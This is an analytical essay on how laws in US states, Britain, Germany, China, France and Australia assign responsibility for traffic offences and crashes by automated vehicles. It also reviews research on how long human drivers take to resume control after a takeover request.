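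The new law also replaces the 2017 reference to the driving system's owner with a reference to the vehicle's owner. In a taxi fleet, one company may own both. But if a private buyer owns a Level 4 car, she would get the ticket for a mistake by its software, although she probably cannot change how it drives.

The law also leaves a gap at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. The clause that makes the driving system the operator covers Levels 3 to 5, but the clause on citations covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. As worded, the two clauses make the system the operator of a Level 3 car while it is engaged, but they don't determine who gets the ticket.

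Texas law assigns the duties that drivers normally have after a collision to "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver. A driverless taxi can stop and wait beside a cyclist it has hit, but nobody can punish the taxi if it drives away. The statute does not specify which person must act on the vehicle's behalf.

### The Texas authorisation

Under the 2025 law, the state can also withdraw a company's authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Companies have needed this authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a page from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). It is free and does not expire. People who use their own automated cars privately do not need it.

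The applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device, can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and have the required registration and insurance. The vehicles must also comply with federal law. The company must give the state police a plan that explains how emergency workers can communicate with its staff and move a vehicle off the road. The department must approve any application that meets these requirements. There is no driving test, so the state relies heavily on the company's statements.

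A company that runs a commercial driverless service without authorisation commits a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. The offence applies to a "person" who operates the vehicles, so the statute is using "operate" in a second sense, since the software is the operator while it drives them. A company would probably not escape liability by arguing that its software had operated the taxis, because the offence is plainly about running a business and the statute provides for punishing corporations. But legislators who give a common word a fictional meaning in one section need to check what the word means in the other sections.

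The department can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, meaning that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. It must first notify the company and allow a reasonable time to correct the fault. If the company certifies that it has corrected the fault, the department normally takes no further action. Otherwise, the department issues a decision, which the company can contest in a review and then a hearing. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the department's final determination, the authorisation is automatically reinstated.

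The department can, however, act immediately when a company fails to update its paperwork. A company whose taxis have injured people may keep its authorisation for longer than one that ignores a request for a document. An emergency power for dangerous driving would seem at least as useful as one for missing documents, although legislators understandably wanted to give engineers time to repair software before the state stopped a fleet.

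### Arizona and Georgia

Arizona also treats the engaged system as the driver or operator when officials assess compliance with traffic law. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the system is "deemed to satisfy electronically all physical acts required by a driver or operator". This provision addresses the kind of problem Google had with the foot control. If a state traffic rule requires a driver to do something by hand, the software can comply electronically, but Arizona cannot change the federal brake standard this way.

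Read literally, the clause goes too far. If a traffic law requires a driver to help an injured cyclist, that help is a physical act, so the clause would treat the software as having given it even if nobody had helped. A court could avoid this result by asking what purpose the legal fiction serves, as the UK Supreme Court did in the seabed diver case. Legislators presumably wanted to let software steer and signal without hands, and it would be surprising if they had also meant to remove the duty to help injured people.

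Arizona establishes in advance who can be cited when a driverless vehicle breaks traffic law. Before a fully autonomous vehicle runs without a human driver, a person or company must submit a signed statement acknowledging, among other things, that it "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" for the vehicle's violations.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 219* (2017), as passed, does not make the software the operator, but defines an operator to include any person who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with its system engaged. This definition could cover the employee who dispatches a taxi, the company that runs the service or the passenger who orders the ride. The operator does not need a driving licence while the system is engaged, but if the taxi ran a red light, someone could still argue that the passenger was its operator.

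As originally introduced, the Georgia bill would have made the manufacturer both "driver" and "operator". HB 248, another Georgia bill of that year, would have made the manufacturer the vehicle's only driver, which Smith (2017) noted with some approval in *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia*.

In Georgia, a driverless taxi meets several of the usual duties after a crash if it stays at the scene and either it or its operator promptly gives the police the required information. This rule is more practical than Arizona's clause because someone or something must still contact the authorities.

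### The case for and against naming the system

The strongest reason to make the system the operator is that it protects passengers. People will take driverless taxis because they are drunk, tired or unable to drive, and a law that made them operators would defeat much of the purpose of the service. Florida's clause prevents this. It also removes the need for a licensed human, and it is closer to the truth than saying that a sleeping passenger or a distant owner was driving.

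The system has no money or licence to lose, so the threat of a fine cannot make it drive more carefully. Unlike the admiralty fiction, the clauses in Florida, Texas and Arizona that name the system do not let the cyclist have the vehicle sold to pay her claim. They also do not make the software a legal person that could own property. Each state therefore needs another rule that holds a person or company responsible.

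Texas and Arizona have such a rule for traffic tickets, but a ticket does not compensate a cyclist whose leg is broken by a driverless taxi. If a human employee had been driving and the cyclist could prove negligence, the employer would normally have to pay. Software cannot owe a duty of care under ordinary negligence law, so the company may argue that there was no negligent driver for whom it could be liable. The cyclist might instead claim that the taxi was a defective product, but proving a defect in driving software may require expensive experts and access to the company's records.

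### A duty of care for the "computer driver"

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want legislators to close this gap with a new legal category, the "computer driver". Under their proposal in *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023), a computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be responsible for any breach, and a victim could sue it for negligence.

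The cyclist would need to show that a careful human would have stopped at the red light and that the failure to stop caused her injury. She would not need to find the faulty line of code. The manufacturer could still argue that she was partly to blame, for instance because she had also ignored a signal. Product liability would remain available, but Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that it should be "a last resort". He suggested that federal law establish the duty and that states then apply their own liability rules.

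Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, call the computer driver a legal fiction and offer wording that legislatures could adopt. They would hold it to the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances, not to that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A fleet's good overall record would not excuse a particular mistake, just as thirty years of careful driving do not excuse a human who runs a red light. The proposed statute would also set a period after a computer hands control to a person during which that person could not be at fault.

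Texas law and the computer driver proposal both use the software's conduct to decide whether something went wrong, then hold someone else responsible, but they differ on who that should be. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, argues that the manufacturer should be responsible, because manufacturers are the ones who need an incentive to produce safe systems. This seems right for privately owned cars, whose owners can do little about the software except stop using it.

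One objection is that the manufacturer would bear too much liability. Marchant (2020), writing before the proposal appeared, warned that manufacturers' liability might grow even as total crashes fell, since they would be liable for accidents that used to be the fault of human drivers. He also expected juries to be especially harsh on unfamiliar AI technology and to award larger punitive damages. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, raises a similar concern that heavy liability could hold back sales of automated vehicles, and mentions a cap on damages as one remedy. It also summarises Koopman's reply that clear rules could increase sales by reassuring buyers about when the manufacturer will pay.

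The proposal is meant to move liability to manufacturers, but it might reduce the problem with juries. Marchant warned about product liability cases, in which jurors may have to judge the design of a complicated system. In a negligence case, they would mostly have to decide whether the taxi should have stopped, a question juries already answer about human drivers.

Lawyers who represent injured people have objected that negligence is the wrong test. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) favours strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness. If a child ran into the road and a computer could have braked in time but no human could, the manufacturer would probably owe nothing under Widen and Koopman's standard, because the computer had driven as well as an attentive human. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would pay. Such cases should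 become more common as driving systems improve, so a human standard that is demanding today may become too lenient.

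## Laws that make a company answer for the driving

A legislature can also require a named company to accept responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the vehicle may drive itself, so officials know in advance whom to approach if something goes wrong. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out such a system in unusual detail, although its main provisions are not yet in force.

### The Law Commissions' proposal

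Parliament took the Act's design from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Over a four-year review, they held more than 350 meetings and analysed more than 400 written responses, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). Their joint report of January 2022 made 75 recommendations. The government based its plans on them in August 2022, and the Act became law in May 2024.

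The Commissions wanted a company, which they called the authorised self-driving entity, to be responsible for every self-driving vehicle. PACTS (2024), a British road safety body, describes this as an entirely new concept. It was new to British law, but the Commissions had used an Australian term, "automated driving system entity", in their first consultation paper.

### Two companies with different duties

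Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation rules must ensure that each authorised vehicle always has an authorised self-driving entity. An authorisation takes effect only when it appears in a public register, which also names the entity. The injured cyclist's lawyer could therefore look up who answers for the taxi.

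The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle meets the standard for self-driving for as long as the authorisation lasts, so delivering a sound product is not enough. The Department for Transport suggests, for instance, that the rules could require a vehicle to keep driving legally when traffic law changes, which would usually mean updating its software.

Some authorised vehicles need a user-in-charge, a person on board who can take over. The taxi in the example does not, so it also needs a no-user-in-charge operator, a licensed company that oversees its journeys. The Department for Transport compares this company to a bus operator. The company has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* adds that it must respond to breakdowns and other incidents.

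| | Authorised self-driving entity | No-user-in-charge operator |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that need one | Every authorised automated vehicle | Those that travel without a user-in-charge |
| How the state accepts the company | As part of the vehicle's authorisation | Through a separate operator licence |
| General responsibility | The vehicle's continuing ability to drive itself safely and legally | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey |
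| After a red light | Faces sanctions, unless the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the whole cause | Faces sanctions if it breached its licensing rules |

Each company must be of good repute, in good financial standing, and competent to carry out its duties. The Act does not prevent one company from holding both roles.

The Act does not define good repute or good financial standing. The government was still asking for views on both when the trade association techUK responded to its questions about the new rules. techUK warned that extra requirements for each vehicle might duplicate checks that companies already face under UN rules. Financial standing may be the harder test for a young software firm with little money. It matters because a regulator cannot collect a penalty from a company that is unable to pay.

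### An imaginary driver at the red light

Under the Act, the vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, "were an individual in control of it". The authorised self-driving entity is then "responsible" for the vehicle, but neither company becomes the driver.

An official judges the taxi using a legal fiction, imagining a person at the controls and asking whether that person would have broken the law. The official must also assume that nobody can prove anything about the mental state of this "notional individual". Running a red light is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, so the taxi committed an infraction. If an offence requires proof that the driver knew or intended something, the taxi cannot commit the equivalent infraction.

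Widen and Koopman's concept of a computer driver also uses a human standard, but as a basis for negligence claims. The British legal fiction determines whether the regulator may act against the entity, and leaves compensation mostly to insurance law.

### What the regulator can do

After an infraction, the Secretary of State may send the entity a compliance notice requiring it to take steps to make similar infractions less likely. The Secretary of State may also impose a monetary penalty. Ministers still have to set the maximum, which may depend on the entity's turnover and that of connected businesses. Basing it on turnover would make sense, since a fine large enough to deter a human driver would do little to deter a large technology company.

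A redress notice requires the entity to make up for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" that road users have suffered. Road users include people carrying out statutory functions on the roads, so a notice could presumably help a fire service whose engine was stuck behind a stalled taxi. It could also require the entity to pay the cyclist, who could recover the money as a debt. But the Secretary of State decides whether to issue a notice, so the cyclist could not count on one.

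The regulator's most powerful sanction is to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which it can do after a single infraction. It must normally warn the entity and consider its response first, but in an urgent case Schedule 1 of the Act lets it suspend immediately and hear from the entity afterwards. The entity can appeal to a tribunal, for example by arguing that the infraction never happened. The Texas authorisation scheme has no equivalent power to suspend immediately for dangerous driving.

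An authorisation may cover a whole type of vehicle, so suspending it could stop every taxi with the same software from driving itself, whereas a court that disqualifies a human removes only one driver from the road. The wider effect makes sense because a fault that affected one taxi at one junction may well be present in all of them.

### The duty to tell the truth

The regulator depends on the two companies to tell it how their vehicles behave. The Department for Transport reports that the Law Commissions found gaps in existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter. The Act therefore creates offences for companies that mislead the regulator about safety.

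The regulator can issue an information notice to demand documents or data, and an interview notice to require a company to produce someone for questioning. That person can be anyone who has done paid work for the company, even if they have no other connection with the United Kingdom, and the interview can take place by video. With a warrant, officials can search the company's premises, including a remote control room.

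Suppose the entity knew from testing that the taxi's cameras misread red lights in low sun, but left this out of a required safety report. Withholding or falsifying such information carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to fourteen years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures somebody. The cyclist's broken leg might well count as a serious injury.

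A company cannot go to prison, so these maximum terms matter only for individuals. The rules may require each company to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits an information offence, that person is also guilty unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager is guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Both would be guilty of the same offence as the company, so they could apparently face the fourteen-year maximum.

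Under these provisions, the company faces regulatory sanctions for bad driving, but its managers can go to prison if it hides what it knew about the driving. This difference makes sense because engineers who feared prosecution for every software error would be tempted to conceal errors, and the regulator needs to hear about them early. But a company that honestly reports a dangerous fault and then keeps its taxis running commits none of these offences. Other criminal law might still apply, but in practice much would depend on how quickly the regulator used its power to suspend.

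### When the company no longer exists

An automated vehicle may outlast the company that answers for it. If there is no longer an authorised self-driving entity, or it can no longer receive a notice, Schedule 1 lets the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the usual warning. The decision takes effect on publication or at a later time the government specifies.

This protects other road users, but it does not provide a successor to maintain the software. The owner of a car with a steering wheel could still drive it, but a taxi without one would be useless until another company took over. The Department for Transport suggests that remotely deactivating a suspended feature would stop people from using it unknowingly, but if the company has collapsed, there may be nobody left to deactivate it.

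A company cannot escape sanctions for past conduct by giving up its role, because the Act still treats it as regulated for that purpose. But this rule is of little use if the company is insolvent.

### What is in force in Britain

No authorised self-driving entity exists yet. The Secretary of State cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on a draft closed only on 9 September 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that, by late July, the government had not published a response to its call for evidence on the wider rules. The government aims to implement the Act fully by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*.

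Some smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act have begun to apply. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses opened on 15 May, but Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaching it did not take effect then.

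In London, the government grants these permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that Transport for London had not said when it would publish guidance on its decisions. The committee wants Transport for London to have the power to license these services itself.

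Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, outside the new scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that their cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible throughout. At that point, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

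### China's draft law

China has proposed a simpler rule. Under a draft amendment to the road traffic law, the manufacturer or importer would be legally responsible if a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its autonomous driving function is active, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). A company that claims the violation had nothing to do with this function would have to provide evidence. The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, gave the draft its first reading on 25 August 2026.

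The rule on evidence is useful because the company usually has the vehicle's data, and a police officer or cyclist does not. Without the rule, the company could claim that a human was driving and leave others to disprove it. A car that is only assisting its driver still counts as a conventional vehicle, so the outcome may depend on when the system was switched on.

Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. The draft also does not specify who is liable while control passes between the system and a person. Zheng warned that a carmaker could deactivate its system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability. He wants clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how they must protect it from tampering.

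This last gap weakens the rule on evidence. A manufacturer that has to prove its system was off may be the only party with the records, and it has a motive to alter them. Britain's Act makes it a crime to destroy or alter safety information that the regulator has required, if the person does so to keep the regulator from getting accurate information. China's draft would need a similar rule for the burden of proof to work as intended.

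The draft does not appear to have had a second reading as of early December 2026. Scholars at a conference on 24 October were still calling for national legislation, according to Legal Daily's *以立法推动技术之治与法律之治融合*. One of them, Huang Lin of Beijing Jiaotong University, complained that local rules conflict on who is responsible and in what order, so courts may decide similar cases differently.

### France, Australia and the American uniform act

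France also holds the manufacturer responsible, but its ordinance of April 2021 goes further and applies criminal law to the driving itself. If an automated system causes death or injury while in control and being used as intended, the manufacturer or its authorised representative can be guilty of unintentional killing or injury. The prosecutor must prove fault, so an unexpected error by the taxi might not lead to a conviction, although a manufacturer that had ignored earlier errors would be easier to convict.

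Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises governments on transport law, has planned a scheme closer to Britain's. A company called the automated driving system entity would have to certify that its system is safe, have a corporate presence in Australia and meet a continuing duty to keep the system safe. Its executives would have duties of their own. Requiring a local presence would help with enforcement, since a regulator may struggle to enforce a penalty against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the country.

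In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes, which have legal force only in states that enact them. Its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act of 2019 provides for an "automated driving provider", a company that declares itself responsible for particular vehicles and becomes their legal driver during automated operation. The act uses the existing vehicle registration system to link each vehicle to its provider.

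### Smith's argument that companies do the driving

The uniform act reflects a view that Smith, the reporter for its drafting committee, has defended for years. He argues that automated vehicles have drivers, and that these drivers are companies. The developer of an automated driving system decides how a vehicle should respond to a red light, tests whether it does so, and keeps updating and supporting it on the road. Smith therefore wants regulators and the public to ask both whether the machine works and whether the company deserves their trust.

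If he is right, calling a company the driver is barely a fiction. Companies always act through something else, usually their employees, and people readily say that a bus company drives children to school. Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in *Meridian* also supports Smith's view. If only legal rules determine which acts count as a company's, lawmakers can write a rule that includes its software's driving.

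The argument also explains why a company's duties should continue after it sells a car. A seller's duties mostly concern the condition of a product when it leaves the factory, while a driver has to drive properly on every trip. A company that can change a car's behaviour with a software update is in some ways more like a driver than a seller.

When a driverless car runs a red light, nobody at the company decided to run it, which makes it harder to treat the company as the driver. Its engineers may have worked hard to prevent that mistake, and any carelessness may have happened months earlier in an office. This makes the company a rather unusual driver, but it does not show that somebody else was driving.

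It is harder to establish what the company knew. If its engineers knew that the cameras misread lights in low sun, a prosecutor might argue that the driver knowingly took a dangerous risk. Courts would then have to decide which engineer's knowledge counts, as they did for the investment managers in *Meridian*. The British Act avoids this question by assuming that nobody can prove what the notional individual was thinking. It deals with the company's knowledge separately, through the information offences.

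### When three companies are involved

Smith's argument is easiest to apply when one company develops the software and runs the fleet, as Waymo often does. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, describes a service that splits these jobs, with Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using Wayve's driving system to carry Uber's customers. If the human driver left the car, it would be less clear who would answer for running a red light.

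Smith's reasoning points to Wayve, because its software would decide whether to stop. The British Act allows the companies to choose the same result but does not require it. The authorised self-driving entity can be any suitable "person", so Ford, Wayve or a joint company might take the role. Uber might become the no-user-in-charge operator.

Suppose Wayve were the entity. If its software mistook a red light for a green one, Wayve would face the sanctions. If Uber had breached its licensing rules by sending out the taxi with mud on a camera, Wayve would avoid them only if that breach had "wholly caused" the infraction. A regulator might argue that the software should have noticed the dirty camera and refused to drive. Wayve would then still be answerable, and the regulator could also penalise Uber for its breach.

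Wayve might even have to answer for a faulty brake that Ford had fitted. This seems harsh, but it lets the regulator act without first working out which component failed. Wayve could protect itself by agreeing with Ford in advance who would bear the cost.

The regulator has less power over companies further down the supply chain. It can send information notices only to the two regulated companies, so it could not use one to question the camera's manufacturer directly. Some respondents told the government that its safety principles should cover suppliers and other third parties, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*.

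China's draft would hold Ford or the car's importer responsible. That is convenient for the police, who can easily identify a car's manufacturer. But Ford may be unable to inspect or change Wayve's software, in which case the penalty would improve the driving only if Ford could put pressure on Wayve. Zheng Xiang, another law professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, raised this kind of problem at the October conference. Legal Daily reports his view that the law does not settle what software suppliers owe to outsiders or what legal status operating platforms have. The law also gives a company no statutory way to recover what it has paid from others in the supply chain.

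Under Britain's more flexible approach, if companies can negotiate over which of them becomes the entity, they have an incentive to choose a subsidiary with few assets, so that a large penalty or claim cannot reach the rest of the group. The main protection is the requirement that the entity be of good financial standing, a term ministers have yet to define.

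## The person in the seat who is not driving

A company can pay a penalty for how a car drives, but someone in the car has to take over when a Level 3 system reaches the edge of its operational design domain. Lawmakers must therefore decide what duties that person has while the car drives itself. British law excuses her from offences that arise from how the car drives. German law still treats her as the driver, but lets her turn her attention away from the road within limits.

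Suppose a commuter switches on her car's automated driving system on a motorway and reads an article on the built-in screen. The car misses a temporary speed limit, and a police camera photographs the car.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the commuter would be a user-in-charge if the government had authorised her car for this kind of use, the system was on, and she was in a position to control the car but was not controlling it. Nobody has this status yet, because the government has not authorised any vehicles.

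Section 47 provides that a user-in-charge does not commit an offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". This exemption covers speeding, running a red light, and mistakes with signals and lights. Penalty charges count as offences for this purpose. The authorised self-driving entity would answer to the regulator for the speeding, and the commuter would owe nothing.

The immunity can also cover a crash that happens after she takes over. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier and she grabs the wheel a moment before it hits. She is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did, unless the offence also results from her own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could presumably consider that she had only a second to act.

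To rely on the immunity, the commuter must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that she had not let a transition demand run out. Much of the evidence will be in the car's records, which she may be unable to read without the company's help. She keeps the immunity even if the government has withdrawn the car's authorisation, as long as she could not reasonably have known.

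### The duties that remain in Britain

Britain also uses a deeming clause. Under section 49, the user-in-charge is "to be taken for the purposes of any enactment to be the driver", but the car's behaviour does not count as hers unless she in fact caused it.

The user-in-charge needs a driving licence and insurance, and she must not be drunk. If the car hits somebody, she has to stop and give her details. She is also responsible for starting the trip in a roadworthy car. Under the Act, she commits a new offence if it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user, when the system was switched on, that the car's condition made it dangerous to use in that way. Worn-out tyres might be an example. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the dangerous condition causes a death.

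Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The car has issued a valid transition demand and the time for taking over has run out.
- The car has stopped somewhere illegal and the user-in-charge chooses to get out and leave it there.
- The car has used a toll road or charging zone and nobody has paid.
- The user-in-charge has tampered with the car so that the system runs where it is not authorised, or knows that somebody else has.

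A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat no longer meets the definition, because she is not in a position to control the car. But under section 49 she still counts as the driver until somebody else takes her place or the system disengages. She may also commit a separate offence, because it is illegal to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless the vehicle is authorised to travel that way and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is again life imprisonment.

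It is less clear whether the commuter may read messages on a phone in her hand. A ban on drivers using phones seems to apply to her, since she is deemed to be driving. She could argue that the ban concerns how a vehicle is driven, but that description is strained when the car is driving itself. Section 50 lets ministers settle questions like this by regulation. The government has asked for views on what legal responsibilities a user-in-charge should have, according to Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*.

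### Germany's driver who may look away

Before 2017, German lawyers had to regard Level 3 driving as unlawful or at least doubtful, according to a research paper from the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act changed this when they came into force on 21 June 2017. Under section 1a, as reproduced in the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is also its driver, even while not steering.

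Section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls. She must stay receptive enough to take over "unverzüglich" (without delay) if the system prompts her to, or if she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

These rules are meant to protect the person in the seat from an accusation of negligence. The German federal government's official evaluation of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), explains that a person who looks away within the rules should not have to fear being held responsible for harm during the automated phase. Someone who looks away while using ordinary driver assistance can still be negligent.

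Both countries therefore treat the commuter as a driver and excuse her for some of what the car does. The British immunity depends mainly on facts that a record can show, such as whether the system was on and whether a demand had expired. In Germany, a court may have to judge how attentive she was and what she should have noticed.

Suppose she looks up from her article and sees that the car is heading for a lane closed by cones, but the system has not prompted her to take over. If she does nothing, the British Act still protects her from liability for driving offences. In Germany, she may have broken her duty to react to obvious circumstances. The German duty is useful and easy to meet here, since she only has to touch the brake. But after a crash, a court may judge a danger obvious even though it was hard to notice at the time.

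### A handover second by second

Suppose the car approaches roadworks that its system cannot handle. It sounds an alarm and gives the commuter ten seconds to take over. The British Act calls this alarm a transition demand and the ten seconds the transition period.

| Moment | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car is speeding and has not yet sounded the alarm | She is immune, and the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator | She is the driver, but is at fault only if she missed something obvious or was not ready to respond |
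| The alarm sounds | She is still immune | She must now take over without delay |
| Six seconds later, she is still reading | She is still immune | She may already be at fault |
| She takes the wheel at seven seconds | She is an ordinary driver, but is not guilty of offences caused by the car's earlier actions if she drives with proper care | She is still the driver and now answers for her own steering and braking |
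| She has not responded after ten seconds | Her immunity ends, unless the car fails to deal with her silence as the rules require | She has broken her duty to take over, unless she can be excused |

The laws differ most during the ten seconds. The British period works like a deadline, so the commuter may finish her paragraph and take over at nine seconds without committing a driving offence. The German evaluation defines "without delay" as without culpable hesitation, judged case by case. A German driver who did the same might therefore be at fault, even though the car's countdown had not ended.

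A deadline is easier for an ordinary person to understand and for a court to apply. The German standard is more flexible. It could fault somebody who wasted six seconds and excuse somebody who needed twelve because she was helping a choking child.

After the British deadline passes, the Act treats the commuter as a driver who acted as she did, in this case by sitting at the wheel and doing nothing. The company keeps some responsibility. If the car breaks the rules on how it must behave when nobody takes over, for instance by carrying on into the roadworks instead of stopping, she is immune from offences that result. Once she produces some evidence that this happened, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

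### How long people take

Neither statute specifies in seconds how long the person has to take control. Section 7 of the British act, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, requires the authorisation rules to make the transition period "long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare to assume, and assume, control". The demand to take control must be perceptible to anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge, including disabled people. German law requires only a "sufficient" reserve of time. The German consumer federation, vzbv, objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill then before parliament did not define a timely request.

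Researchers have measured takeovers in many experiments, mostly in driving simulators. A participant typically lets the simulated car drive, reads or plays a game, and then hears an alarm. The takeover time runs from when the alarm sounds, or a hazard appears, until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had little reason to hurry. People generally took longer when they had more time, so a long takeover does not prove that somebody could not have acted sooner.

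What people were doing also mattered. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. People were about a second faster on their second attempt than on their first. These averages should be treated with caution because a real driver may go months without a takeover and then face one with no recent practice, and because only five of the studies used a real car.

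Averages also don't show the slowest people, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the same team, pointed out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual participants could have taken much longer than the mean times. They also noted that the review measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Many experiments give them seven, although some studies suggest that this is too short for a distracted driver to understand the traffic. In studies that recommended an allowance, people needed 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended time left a buffer of another six seconds.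 But drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long each driver will need.

Several more recent studies looked at what happens after the person takes over. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, put 118 people aged 20 to 60 in a simulator and had them read a moving text for about six minutes. A car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, while two faster cars were coming up in the next lane. Of the 113 people in the final analysis, 50 hit something, usually the first of the faster cars. The result shows that many people can make a serious mistake even with eight seconds' warning, but it doesn't predict how often real takeovers fail, because the researchers chose a scenario in which they expected about half the participants to crash.

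Sleep makes the problem worse. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues let 24 volunteers who were short of sleep nap in a simulator while the car drove, then woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. After deeper sleep, their heart rates had risen but their brain activity was still sluggish, and they made more driving errors than when they had already been awake before the alarm. The researchers advise either not waking people from deep sleep to drive or giving them enough time to recover first.

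Evidence from real roads mostly concerns Level 2, where the human is supposed to be watching. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead as the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the cars came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover. These drivers often intervened because something was already going wrong, so the handover did not necessarily cause the danger, but they were still resolving it after the assistance had switched off.

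### Whether the legal allowances are realistic

The UN rule on automated lane-keeping systems normally gives a driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. That seems long enough for someone awake in the driver's seat to get her hands on the wheel. It is well above the average takeover time and slightly above the average that Liang and colleagues' figures imply with the buffer included.

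It is much less clear that ten seconds is enough to drive well. In a simulator study summarised in the Bundesregierung's evaluation, Petermann-Stock and colleagues found signs that people were still working out the traffic situation after they had taken over. In other experiments covered by the evaluation, drivers often failed to check their mirrors before taking over. The British standard could take account of this, because it requires time to "prepare" to take control. If regulators read that word to mean only moving one's hands to the wheel, people will become legally responsible for the driving before they know what is around them.

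No fixed period for taking back control suits everyone. A period long enough for someone waking from deep sleep would be needlessly long for someone already watching the road, and the system may not detect problems early enough to provide it. Forbidding sleep and having the car check for it would probably help more than adding ten seconds. Germany's duty to stay receptive effectively forbids sleep, but sections 46 to 52 of the British Act do not mention sleep.

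Some cars warn the driver far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests in which two cars reached their systems' limits and left their lanes. They warned the driver only about half a second beforehand. No legal rule could make that a fair handover. Under the British Act, a demand to take over that did not comply with the authorisation rules would not end a user-in-charge's immunity.

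### The moral crumple zone

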